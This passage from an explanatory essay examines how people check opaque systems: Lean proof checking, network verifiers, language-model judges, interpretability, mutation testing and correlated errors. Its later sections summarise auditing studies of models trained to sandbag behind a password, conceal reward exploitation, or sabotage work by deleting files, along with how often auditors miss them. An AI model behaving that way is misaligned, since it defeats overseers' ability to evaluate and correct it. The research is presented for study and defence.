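De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. Kumar's file also passed nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Nanoda did check that part of the definition, but the week-old version that passed the file had an unrelated fault, and the proof happened to depend on both faults. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the report.

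In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, the computer scientist Paulson (2026) wrote that he thinks Lean's kernel contains too much, and that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an unsound proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted. Two days later de Moura reported that an AI model specialised in security had found further mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This is close to the kind of case Paulson had not seen, though these mistakes were found by a deliberate search rather than through somebody's failed proof.

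People now use many checkers together. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the checks he ran that day. The kernel accepted all 175,187 files, and two independently written checkers accepted the whole proof. He ran these checks with the help of Claude Code, an AI programming tool, so an opaque system also took part in the checking. This would be worrying if his were the only results, but anyone with a large enough computer could repeat the checks, and dozens of people reported that the code compiled and produced the same proof file.

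*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof a day after publication. Two of the checkers the communities relied on come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is sound. The programmer Breitner wrote one of these checkers. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he recalls that people had begun to fear that AI agents might exploit a fault in the kernel instead of proving a theorem. He has not yet seen an agent do so unless someone asked it to.

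### The statement still needs a reader

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the statement written at its head, but not that this is the statement people meant. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

for any whole number n greater than 2. Suppose someone who writes this in Lean carelessly requires n to be greater than 2 and less than 3. No whole number fits, so the statement is true for the trivial reason that it covers nothing. The kernel would accept a very short proof, and would be right to. A course page, Adam Mickiewicz University's *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, warns students about just this danger, that a passed check can certify the wrong theorem.

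So people still have to read the final statement and the definitions it uses, but they can skip the millions of lines in between. They also have to know which axioms the proof assumes, because anyone who adds a theorem to the axioms can prove it in one step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that its 13-million-line proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate program confirmed that the theorem matches the version in Mathlib, Lean's community-maintained mathematical library. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities put the statement in its own file and used two independent tools to compare it with Alpöge's theorem. Experts in Lean and in number theory had already vetted the statement.

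Not every statement is so short. To check the classification of finite simple groups, a reader must make sure that Lean's definitions describe the right sixteen infinite families of one type and the right 26 exceptional groups, among others. For an OpenAI model's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, it took a committee of five physicists to check that the Lean version corresponded to the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. There was also a 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, which the committee members said they "do not claim to fully understand".

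The check doesn't extend to that kind of written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give a simple example. The polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof of this, which factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the same argument in Lean. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

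Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. In one place, the written paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the nearest Lean result needs five. They claim only that Lean hasn't checked the written argument, not that the argument is wrong. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer could solve. The result concerns handling all possible texts, so a few experts can still agree on what one carefully written statement means.

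Being confident that a theorem is true doesn't mean understanding it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians thought the Navier–Stokes proof was correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages. They wanted new methods for studying fluids, which the proof's list of valid steps didn't provide. The proof is still enough for someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true.

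### No theorem about pneumonia

The hospital can't have the same kind of assurance for its network, because the claim "this patient has pneumonia" is about her lungs and doesn't follow from any set of axioms. A radiologist's label and the later course of her illness are evidence for the claim, but neither is a proof that a small program could check line by line.

The approach also works for tasks where people can state exactly what counts as success, which they can't do for reading an X-ray. A program can check that a timetable never puts two classes in one room, or that a piece of code sorts every list correctly, no matter who or what produced it.

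People can still prove some things about the network itself. A **neural-network verifier** is a program that tries to prove that a network's outputs meet some condition for every input in a given region, including the infinitely many that nobody has tried. The usual condition for an image classifier is that small changes to an image never change the answer.

Consider a toy network that reads two pixels, x and y, with two neurons:

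h₁ = max(0, x + y − 0.5)

h₂ = max(0, x − y)

It reports pneumonia if h₁ − h₂ is above zero. For an image with x = 0.6 and y = 0.5, the score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If each pixel can change by up to 0.05, h₁ is at least 0.5 and h₂ is at most 0.2. This short calculation shows that the score is at least 0.3 for every image in the region.

The same method fails if each pixel may change by up to 0.2. It shows that h₁ is at least 0.2 and h₂ is at most 0.5, which only guarantees a score of at least −0.3. But h₁ is lowest when x is 0.4, and h₂ is highest when x is 0.8, so the two can't happen together. A verifier can avoid this problem by bounding the score separately for two cases. If x is greater than y, the score simplifies to 2y − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. If not, h₂ is zero and the score is at least 0.2. The network therefore reports pneumonia for every image in the larger region too.

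Splitting gives exact answers, but the computation it needs can grow quickly, because n neurons that can be on or off have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Verifiers therefore use rough bounds and split cases only when those bounds are not enough. Large networks and large regions are still much harder to verify than small ones.

The greater limitation for the hospital is that the proof shows only that the network's answer stays the same when an image changes slightly. If the network misses early pneumonia in one image, a verifier may prove that it also misses it in every slightly lighter or darker copy. The proof would be correct, but the patient would still go untreated. Images from the bedside machine differ from the others by far more than a small change to each pixel, so a proof about slight changes to one image doesn't cover them.

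Verifiers are more useful when engineers can state a requirement in terms of the inputs. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues studied prototype networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 neurons and a handful of inputs, such as the other aircraft's distance, direction and speed. For most of the networks, they proved that the advice would never be "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was close, straight ahead and approaching. Caltech's *Anima Anandkumar and Sergei Gukov Receive AIMath DARPA Grant* mentions a more recent tool, TorchLean, which extends verification with Lean to networks that control machines and to those that must respect physical laws. For both kinds of network, people already have equations to compare the network with.

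### A checker needs a check

When there is nothing exact to prove, people often use checkers that they understand no better than the system. If they rely on a language model to approve the hospital's network, they need a reason to trust the language model. Using a second model to check the first leads to a regress, because they then need a reason to trust the second.

A 2020 experiment gives an idea of how much a weak checker can distort a result. In *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem*, Guerriero used 20,000 images to test a network that reads handwritten digits, and compared two automatic checkers with the true labels. One checker applied rules, some written by hand and others learned from data. The other took a majority vote of the network under test and two similar networks. If all three disagreed, this checker counted the tested network as right.

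| Checker | Average failures reported in 20,000 tests | Average true failures |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | about 1,540 | about 790 |
| Majority vote | about 290 | about 800 |

The rules underestimated the network's reliability, and the vote greatly overestimated it. The vote missed at least 64 per cent of the real failures, presumably in part because similar networks make similar mistakes. Guerriero prefers the rules, since underestimating reliability is usually the safer error. However, some of his rules relied on knowing whether each digit was really below 5. That is part of the right answer, and few testers would have it.

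If the hospital's checker caught only 36 per cent of misread X-rays, 1,000 images without a reported failure would support a much weaker claim. The network's true error rate could be nearly three times as high with the same chance of a clean report, so the 95 per cent limit would rise from 3 in 1,000 to about 8.3 in 1,000. The hospital can make this correction only if it knows the 36 per cent figure. Guerriero could calculate his checkers' errors because he had the true labels.

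### How carmakers classify their tools

Engineers faced the regress long before language models, because they build and test safety-critical software with other software. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, gives engineers a procedure for deciding how much confidence they need in a tool, and doesn't require them to understand every tool they use.

They first consider what the tool could do wrong. If a malfunction could neither put a fault into a safety-related part of the car nor leave one undetected, the tool needs no special treatment. If it could, they estimate how likely the rest of the development process is to prevent or catch the tool's mistake. The answer gives a **tool confidence level**:

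| Confidence that someone or something will prevent or catch the tool's mistake | Level |
|---|---|
| High | TCL1 |
| Medium | TCL2 |
| Lower, or unknown | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At the other levels, engineers can qualify a tool by citing its record in earlier use, assessing how its makers developed it, validating it against its requirements, or choosing one whose makers followed a safety standard. Where a failure of the car would be most dangerous, the standard favours the last two methods over a good record.

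Suppose a carmaker uses a language model to label the camera images on which it tests an automatic braking system. A wrong label could hide a failure to detect a pedestrian. If people independently relabel every image and investigate each disagreement, the model may be at TCL1. If nobody checks the labels, the model belongs at TCL3, even if it performs well.

Qualifying the model at TCL3 would be difficult. Every update would restart its track record. Safety standards for software mostly assume that developers write requirements and then write code to meet them. Validation also needs requirements, and "label pedestrians correctly" is no easier to define in pixels than pneumonia is. In practice, the carmaker would have to check a sample of the model's labels against labels from a source it already trusts.

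It may be easier to move the tool to a lower level by arranging for something else to catch its mistakes. How much evidence is needed to trust an opaque checker depends on what happens when it is wrong, and a carmaker can change that without learning anything about how the model works.

### Language models as judges

AI developers now use language models to grade far more conversations than people could read. According to Business Standard, Anthropic recommended testing models over whole conversations in a paper of 13 November 2026. One model plays the user and adapts to the answers of the model being tested, which fails if any answer is inappropriate. If a language model also grades the conversation, then the system being tested, the source of the test inputs and the checker are all opaque.

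Anthropic warned that such judges may miss harmful information, prefer longer answers, or favour models made by the same company. Wording that makes no difference to the harm can also change the verdict. For example, a judge may rate an answer as safe because it contains a warning, although the dangerous instructions are still there.

The order of the answers can affect a judge's verdict too. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues asked language models to choose the better of two similar answers, then swapped the answers and asked again. GPT-4, the best judge they tried, gave the same verdict both times in only 65 per cent of cases. Models have improved a lot since then, so the figure is weak evidence about current judges. The test is still useful because the tester doesn't need to know which answer is better. If a judge gives opposite verdicts on the same pair, at least one is wrong unless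 the answers are equally good. A consistent judge can still be wrong, since one that always preferred the longer answer would pass the test.

Developers have to check whether the verdicts are right by comparing them with something else, usually experts' judgments. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced TASTE, a benchmark that measures how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. According to Business Standard, the model Anthropic tested agreed with experienced researchers in 60 per cent of cases. How good this result is depends on how often experts agree with one another; it would be respectable if they agreed only slightly more often than that. Judging research proposals is also much harder than noticing that an answer contains a recipe for poison, so the figure doesn't apply to every use of a model as a judge.

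Even high agreement can mislead when failures are rare. Suppose a judge agrees with experts on 99 per cent of answers, and 1 per cent of the answers are harmful. A judge that passed every answer would score just as well. A developer who wants to rely on a report of no failures needs to know what share of harmful answers the judge catches, which the overall agreement rate doesn't show.

### Explanations of an opaque system

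**Interpretability tools** are another kind of checker. They are meant to show what a trained network computes internally, for example by highlighting the parts of an X-ray that most affected the answer. If they worked well enough, people could move a system from the bottom row of the table to the top. But the tools themselves are often hard to understand.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps a language model took to produce its answers. They replaced parts of the model with a second trained network whose units were easier to label, then altered the original model to test their account. They reported that the method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In one case, the model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When they asked how it had reached the answer,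 it described the school method of carrying the one, so its explanation was poor evidence of what it had done.

Suppose the tools improve until they describe a network perfectly. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that scientists still couldn't conclude from this how the world works. They distinguish three things:

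f ← h ← g

Here f is the real phenomenon, h is the network trained to predict it, and g is an explanation of the network. The network is reliable if its predictions match what happens, and the explanation is faithful if it matches the network. Neither condition requires the network to reach its answers the way nature produces the outcomes, so a scientist can meet both perfectly and still be wrong about the causes.

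For example, the pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low-risk because doctors had given them extra care. A faithful explanation of the model would show that asthma lowers the predicted risk. Anyone who took this as a fact about the disease would conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia. Finding the real cause required knowing about the care the patients had received.

Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation can suggest hypotheses for scientists to test by other means. They also agree with reliabilists that people can rely on a network's predictions without knowing how it makes them, so their argument gives the hospital no reason to doubt the network's error rate. Interpretability tools also remain valuable, because the hospital often wants to know about the network rather than the disease. If a faithful explanation shows that the network relies on marks in the margin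 of the image, the hospital learns that the network may fail wherever staff don't make such marks.

But the hospital would first have to know that the explanation was faithful. It could ask a radiologist whether the tool highlights the diseased part of the lung, but Oh and Jin point out that this comparison supports the explanation only if the network already responds to the right features. If the network relied on the marginal marks, the radiologist would approve of a tool that wrongly highlighted the lung and think a tool that correctly highlighted the marks was broken. A better test would be to change the marks and see whether the network's answer changes, since this compares the explanation with the network rather than with medical opinion.

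### Could anyone know enough about a far more capable system?

Some people doubt that any of these methods would be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match or surpass people at most intellectual work. Suppose its developers are about to let it carry out a plan that will change the world. The sceptics consider three grounds that might justify even 50 per cent confidence that the results will be good, and they reject each one.

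The developers might inspect the plan before anyone carries it out. But people may be unable to judge a plan that no person could have devised. It might include long sequences of DNA that supposedly encode a useful molecular factory, and the developers couldn't be sure the sequences encoded nothing else. A real plan would also branch, with later steps depending on experimental results. To approve it, the developers would have to trust the system's future thinking as well as the written plan.

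Developers might gain confidence in a system by understanding its thinking. The sceptic replies that developers train such systems rather than design them, and have little grasp of what goes on inside. The sceptic is least sure of this objection, since interpretability research might succeed. Finally, developers might rely on the system's record. But there may be no safe, small-scale version of an action that changes the world, and a clever enough system might be able to tell a test from the real thing.

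Combining these grounds doesn't obviously help. If the developers trust an interpretability tool because it worked on earlier systems, their confidence again rests on a track record, which may not apply to the new system.

Lean is a partial answer to the first objection. People can check some outputs far beyond their own abilities if they can say exactly what would make the output correct. The developers could demand proofs that particular pieces of software in the plan meet their specifications, but they couldn't demand a proof that the plan as a whole will have good consequences, because nobody can state exactly what would count as good consequences.

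A better reply questions the assumption that the first dangerous system will arrive suddenly and be able to overpower everyone else, so that nobody gains experience with anything similar. The sceptic's case is strongest under this assumption, which the sceptic acknowledges while finding a slower transition hard to picture. If abilities grow in smaller steps, developers can try their tools on each system while they still have other ways to check the results, and can limit what the next system may do until the tools have been shown to work on it. The tools then need a track record on systems similar to the next one, rather than on systems similar to the final one.

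This reply doesn't guarantee that the steps will be small enough, or that a tool that worked on one system will work on the next. It also requires developers to measure how often their checkers miss flaws, which they must do while they still have another way to find those flaws.

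## Planted flaws and independent checks

Measuring how often a checker misses flaws requires known flaws, so people can plant some and count how many the checker finds. They can also give the same system to a second checker and hope it catches what the first one missed. Scientists used both methods to gain confidence in microscopes and thermometers long before anyone tried them on software.

### Grids, boiling water and gravitational waves

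In 1981 the philosopher Ian Hacking asked why biologists are entitled to believe what they see through microscopes when few of them could explain the physics involved. One of his answers concerns the tiny metal grids on which they mount specimens. A technician draws a large grid in ink, writes a letter in each square, shrinks the drawing photographically and deposits metal along the lines. The finished grid is too small to read with the naked eye, but a microscope shows the same letters in the same squares. Hacking thought it would be absurd to doubt the microscope here, because people made the grid and know what is on it.

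His other answer concerns small dark spots in blood platelets, which an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope both show in the same squares of the grid. The two instruments rely on different physical processes, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if both produced the same false spots in the same places.

Thermometers were harder to check. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how early thermometer makers couldn't test whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter without already having a way to measure temperature. They had two fairly good known cases, the freezing and boiling points of water, but these were little help in checking a reading of 300 degrees. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested only whether thermometers of the same kind agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different glass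 gave different readings at high temperatures, so they couldn't all be right. Air thermometers still agreed when he changed the density of the air inside. This didn't prove that they were accurate, but they had passed a test that mercury thermometers failed.

The sociologist Harry Collins doubted that calibration can settle a dispute about what an instrument ought to find. His main example was the physicist Joseph Weber, who announced in 1969 that heavy aluminium bars had detected gravitational waves. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. Either their detectors were poor or there were no waves strong enough for such detectors to pick up. To tell whether a detector is good, people have to see whether it gives the right result. But the right result depends on whether the waves exist, and finding that out takes a good detector. Collins called this the experimenters' regress,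 and argued that physicists escaped it by judging each detector on whether it gave the result they already expected.

Weber's critics fed electrical pulses of known energy into the bars, and their analysis picked up more of the pulses than Weber's did. Weber answered that real gravitational waves might have a different shape, which his analysis might detect better. Collins concluded that calibration persuades only those who already accept that the planted signal resembles the one they are looking for.

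The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that the critics had other good reasons. Weber had reported that his detector and one at another laboratory responded at the same moments. But the two laboratories recorded the time differently, and the matching events were about four hours apart. Someone can recognize this mistake without having an opinion about gravitational waves.

In September 2010, a few members of the LIGO and Virgo teams secretly added a false signal to the detectors' data so that their colleagues' expectations wouldn't influence the test. Their colleagues found the signal and drafted a paper announcing a discovery before learning in March 2011 that it was fake. The test showed that the teams could find a signal of that shape without being told it was there, but not whether they would notice a shape that nobody had predicted.

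### Faults planted in programs

Harlan Mills of IBM proposed a similar test for software in the early 1970s. Someone plants S faults in a program without telling the testers where they are. The testers find s of them, along with n natural faults that the programmers made by accident. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the testers have found the same share of each, so the total number of natural faults is about

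N = n × S / s

Suppose someone plants 50 faults, and the testers find 40 of them and 20 natural ones. If the testers also found 80 per cent of the natural faults, there are an estimated 25 in all, of which five remain to be found. But if natural faults are only half as likely to be found as planted ones, the testers have found 40 per cent of the natural faults, so there are 50 in all, of which 30 remain.

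The method also gives a confidence level when testers find no natural faults. Suppose someone plants 19 faults, and the testers continue until they have found all 19, without finding a natural one. If the program contained a natural fault that was as easy to find as the planted ones, all 20 faults would be equally likely to be found last, so the chance of the natural one coming last would be only 1 in 20. The testers can therefore claim, at the 95 per cent confidence level, that the program contains no such fault. The claim doesn't cover faults that are harder to find than the planted ones, and those are the most likely to have survived earlier tests.

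Planting faults by hand is slow, and people plant the kinds they can think of. A machine can instead make the small random changes that Groce describes. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward described this method, called **mutation testing**, in 1978. A mutant is a copy of the program with one such change, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail.

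In the tax calculator, changing the rate from 0.20 to 0.21 would make almost any test with a large income fail. Changing "at most 10,000" to "equals 10,000" recreates the typing mistake, which only a test below 10,000 can catch. Changing "at most" to "below" doesn't change the result, because the tax on exactly 10,000 is zero in either branch. No test can catch that mutant, so someone has to recognise it as harmless and leave it out of the score.

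Programmers make more complicated mistakes than these, so a high mutation score is useful only if tests that catch small artificial faults also catch real ones. In 2014 René Just and colleagues tested this on 357 faults that developers had made and later corrected in five Java programs. For 73 per cent of the faults, tests that exposed the real fault also caught additional mutants of the common kinds. For 17 per cent, no kind of mutant was a good substitute, often because the programmer had chosen the wrong algorithm. In 2018 Mike Papadakis and colleagues found that larger collections of tests catch more mutants and more real faults simply because they are larger. Among collections of equal size, the link between catching mutants and catching real faults was weak.

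Mutants are therefore more useful for identifying weak test sets than for measuring how good a strong one is. A test set that misses most mutants will probably miss real faults too, but one that catches 90 per cent of mutants may catch a much smaller share of real faults.

Neural networks add another difficulty, because training one again produces a different network even when the data and the program stay the same. A tester can create a mutant by damaging the training data or the training program, for instance by swapping some of the labels on the hospital's X-rays, and then training a new network. Suppose undamaged networks score between 94 and 96 per cent on the hospital's test, and damaged ones between 93 and 95. A tester who trains one of each may find that the damaged network does better. Tambon's doctoral thesis, *Who Tests the Testers?* (2024), addresses this problem by replacing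 the verdict that a test did or didn't catch a mutant with a probability that accounts for how much results vary between rounds of training.

### Audits of models with hidden flaws

Researchers plant flaws in language models through training. They call the flawed models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. In an **auditing game**, one team trains a flaw into a model, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is.

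Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to exploit mistakes in the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Three of four human teams discovered the objective. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh each time. In July 2025 Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that solved the same game in 13 per cent of its attempts. It often settled on an early guess and stopped looking elsewhere. When the researchers ran many copies and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Another agent, which held hundreds of conversations with each model, found seven of ten planted behaviours,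 but people had to read the many suspicious conversations it collected.

#### A game the auditors lost

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners set a harder problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025). They tested whether auditors can recognise a model that conceals its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. A red team prepared five models. Two did worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were benign. The red team was allowed to give any of the five odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

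The auditors, known as the blue team, first spent up to 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and measuring internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, flagging all three benign models as sandbagging and missing one of the two sandbaggers. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly, about as many as they could expect to get right by tossing a coin for each model.

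After the researchers trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a question from the test, it performed at its full ability. This training sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. But a developer who only wants to know what a model can do could train every model this way before testing it, without identifying which ones were sandbagging.

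#### A game the auditors won

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic carries out before it releases a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting files or writing faulty code, but did not train them to hide it from an audit. Two benign models served as controls. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts across the five models. A researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five models correctly.

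The agent's own summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually recognised sabotage in individual transcripts, but those transcripts were lost among thousands of others, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found the other two by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

Catching three out of three is weak evidence of a high detection rate. An audit that catches only 37 per cent of such saboteurs would have a 5 per cent chance of catching three in a row. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an audit catches at least 90 per cent, auditors would have to find 29 planted flaws out of 29.

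#### Fifty-six flawed models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) produced a larger sample of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions or a habit of inventing citations. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on example conversations and others on invented documents that describe it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess.

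An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses named the behaviour. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone. Adding the best tool, which used another model to write many varied passages for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools that examine a model's internal activity helped with some models and made results worse with others. The agent's success rate fell to 22 per cent with one that altered this activity to make the model more honest, partly because the altered models reported faults they didn't have.

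The training method mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51 per cent of the time with the easiest group of models and 22 per cent with the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, even though an agent allowed ten guesses will wrongly report a planted behaviour in a clean model.

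### What a detection rate is worth

Suppose a company thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that its new model has a hidden flaw, which means odds of 1 to 4. Its audit has caught 90 per cent of planted flaws and raised a false alarm on 10 per cent of clean models. (Kaur's calculation for teams of experts needed the same two rates.) A clean result therefore has a 10 per cent chance if the model is flawed and a 90 per cent chance if it isn't. The odds of a flaw after a clean result are

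1/4 × 0.10/0.90 = 1/36

which is a probability of 2.7 per cent. Now suppose the audit catches only half of natural flaws. The odds become

1/4 × 0.50/0.90 = 5/36

and the probability is 12 per cent. The company would think it had reduced the risk from 20 per cent to less than 3, when it had not even halved it.

The table repeats the calculation with rates from *AuditBench* and the same invented false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. The comparison is rough, because an auditor might sense that something is wrong with a model without being able to name it.

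| Share of natural flaws the audit catches | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 2.7 per cent |
| 58 per cent (best tool) | 10 per cent |
| 35.5 per cent (conversation only) | 15 per cent |
| 22 per cent (hardest models) | 18 per cent |
| No audit | 20 per cent |

At the bottom of this range, a clean audit is hardly a severe test in Mayo's sense, since most flawed models would pass it.

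### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Weber's objection to the electrical pulses applies to all these exercises. A company can measure how often its audit catches planted flaws, but not how often it catches unintended ones, which is what the company wants to know.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, studied how much the planting method matters. They trained small language models to treat false claims about baking cakes as true, to favor Italian food, or to mention submarines whenever military matters came up. They used seven training methods for each habit and adjusted the training until every version showed the habit about equally often. They then tried four tools for detecting a habit in a model's internal activity.

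The results still varied widely between versions that behaved alike. With one tool, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity, investigators identified the habit 41 per cent of the time in models that had learned it directly, but only 16 per cent of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. When the researchers mixed the habit into the ordinary training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the resulting versions were among the hardest of the directly trained models for this tool. Since natural flaws presumably arise during ordinary training, an audit tested on the usual planted flaws may look better than it is.

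Planting can also make a flaw harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 models from the same collection and found that the training had damaged some of them. One kept repeating itself when asked ordinary questions. Another of the tools, which translates a model's intermediate activity into words, revealed the habits more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). In a second collection, Wang and colleagues replaced 80 damaged models with versions trained by a gentler method. The tool became better at revealing hidden rules in the models whose general abilities improved most.

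These are small models with harmless quirks, so the figures may not apply to the large models that companies sell. But the figures show that the error can go in either direction, so a company can't correct for it just by lowering its detection rate. It can plant flaws in several ways and rely on the lowest rate instead of the average. It can also collect natural flaws that users discovered after earlier models were released and check whether the audit would have found them, though this collection will leave out any flaw that no one has noticed yet.

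### Half the misses in common

A second checker might catch what the first one misses. Suppose a company has 1,000 flawed models and two checkers that each miss 100 of them. If the checkers fail independently, the second will miss a tenth of the 100 that got past the first, so ten flawed models, or 1 per cent, will get past both.

Now suppose the two checkers share a blind spot that hides 50 of the models, and each also misses 50 of the remaining 950 by chance. Both will miss all 50 in the blind spot and two or three others, or about 5 per cent of the models. A third checker with the same blind spot would probably catch the other two or three but none of the 50.

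In the company's example, two clean results from independent checkers would lower the chance of a flaw from 20 per cent to 0.3 per cent. With the common blind spot, they lower it only to 1.6 per cent. (Both figures assume that the false alarms are independent.)

#### Twenty-seven programmers

Engineers once hoped to get this benefit through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions together, and use the majority answer. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They weren't allowed to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million inputs.

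The programs were individually very reliable, but at least two of them failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than if their failures had been independent. Eight failed at once on a couple of inputs.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown in 1985 why programmers who never meet can still make the same mistakes. Let d be the share of programmers who would get a particular input wrong. The chance that one program fails on a random input is the average of d over all inputs. The chance that two separately written programs both fail is the average of d², and

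average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d

If programs failed independently, there would be only the first term. The second term is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose half of all programmers get 1 input in 100 wrong, and nobody gets the rest wrong. One program then fails on 5 inputs in 1,000. Two programs fail together on 2.5 in 1,000, which is 100 times the rate expected if they failed independently.

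Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later pointed out that two teams could fail on the same input less often than if their failures were independent, provided their methods were so different that the inputs hard for one team were easy for the other. Having the teams work separately doesn't guarantee that their methods will differ in this way.

#### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They used five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs failed on exactly the same inputs even though they came from different companies' agents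 or were written in different programming languages.

Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. Part of the task was to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes much larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle with a radius of 5 contains them all. If the given circle had a radius of 6, the faulty programs would wrongly reject these points.

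Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they take as strong evidence that voting is useful. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. The groups that failed did so on about 415 inputs on average, and on 419 at most. Voting removed the mistakes that programs made alone, but these remaining failures are what one would expect if two of a group's three members usually shared the mistake about circles.

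### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers often ask several language models to judge an answer and accept the majority verdict. The evidence suggests that choosing models from different companies reduces their shared mistakes less than people hope.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. Models from the same company made the same mistakes more often, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for shared companies and designs. A model used as a judge tended to overrate weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

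Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information a panel of nine models from seven families provides. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correction that survey statisticians use for similar prompts also works for judges. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine provided as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise this number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. The panel's majority was right on 72.0 per cent of the questions, and the best single judge on 71.8.

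Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, and deliberately included questions on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable answers. Also, the judges were older models such as GPT-4o.

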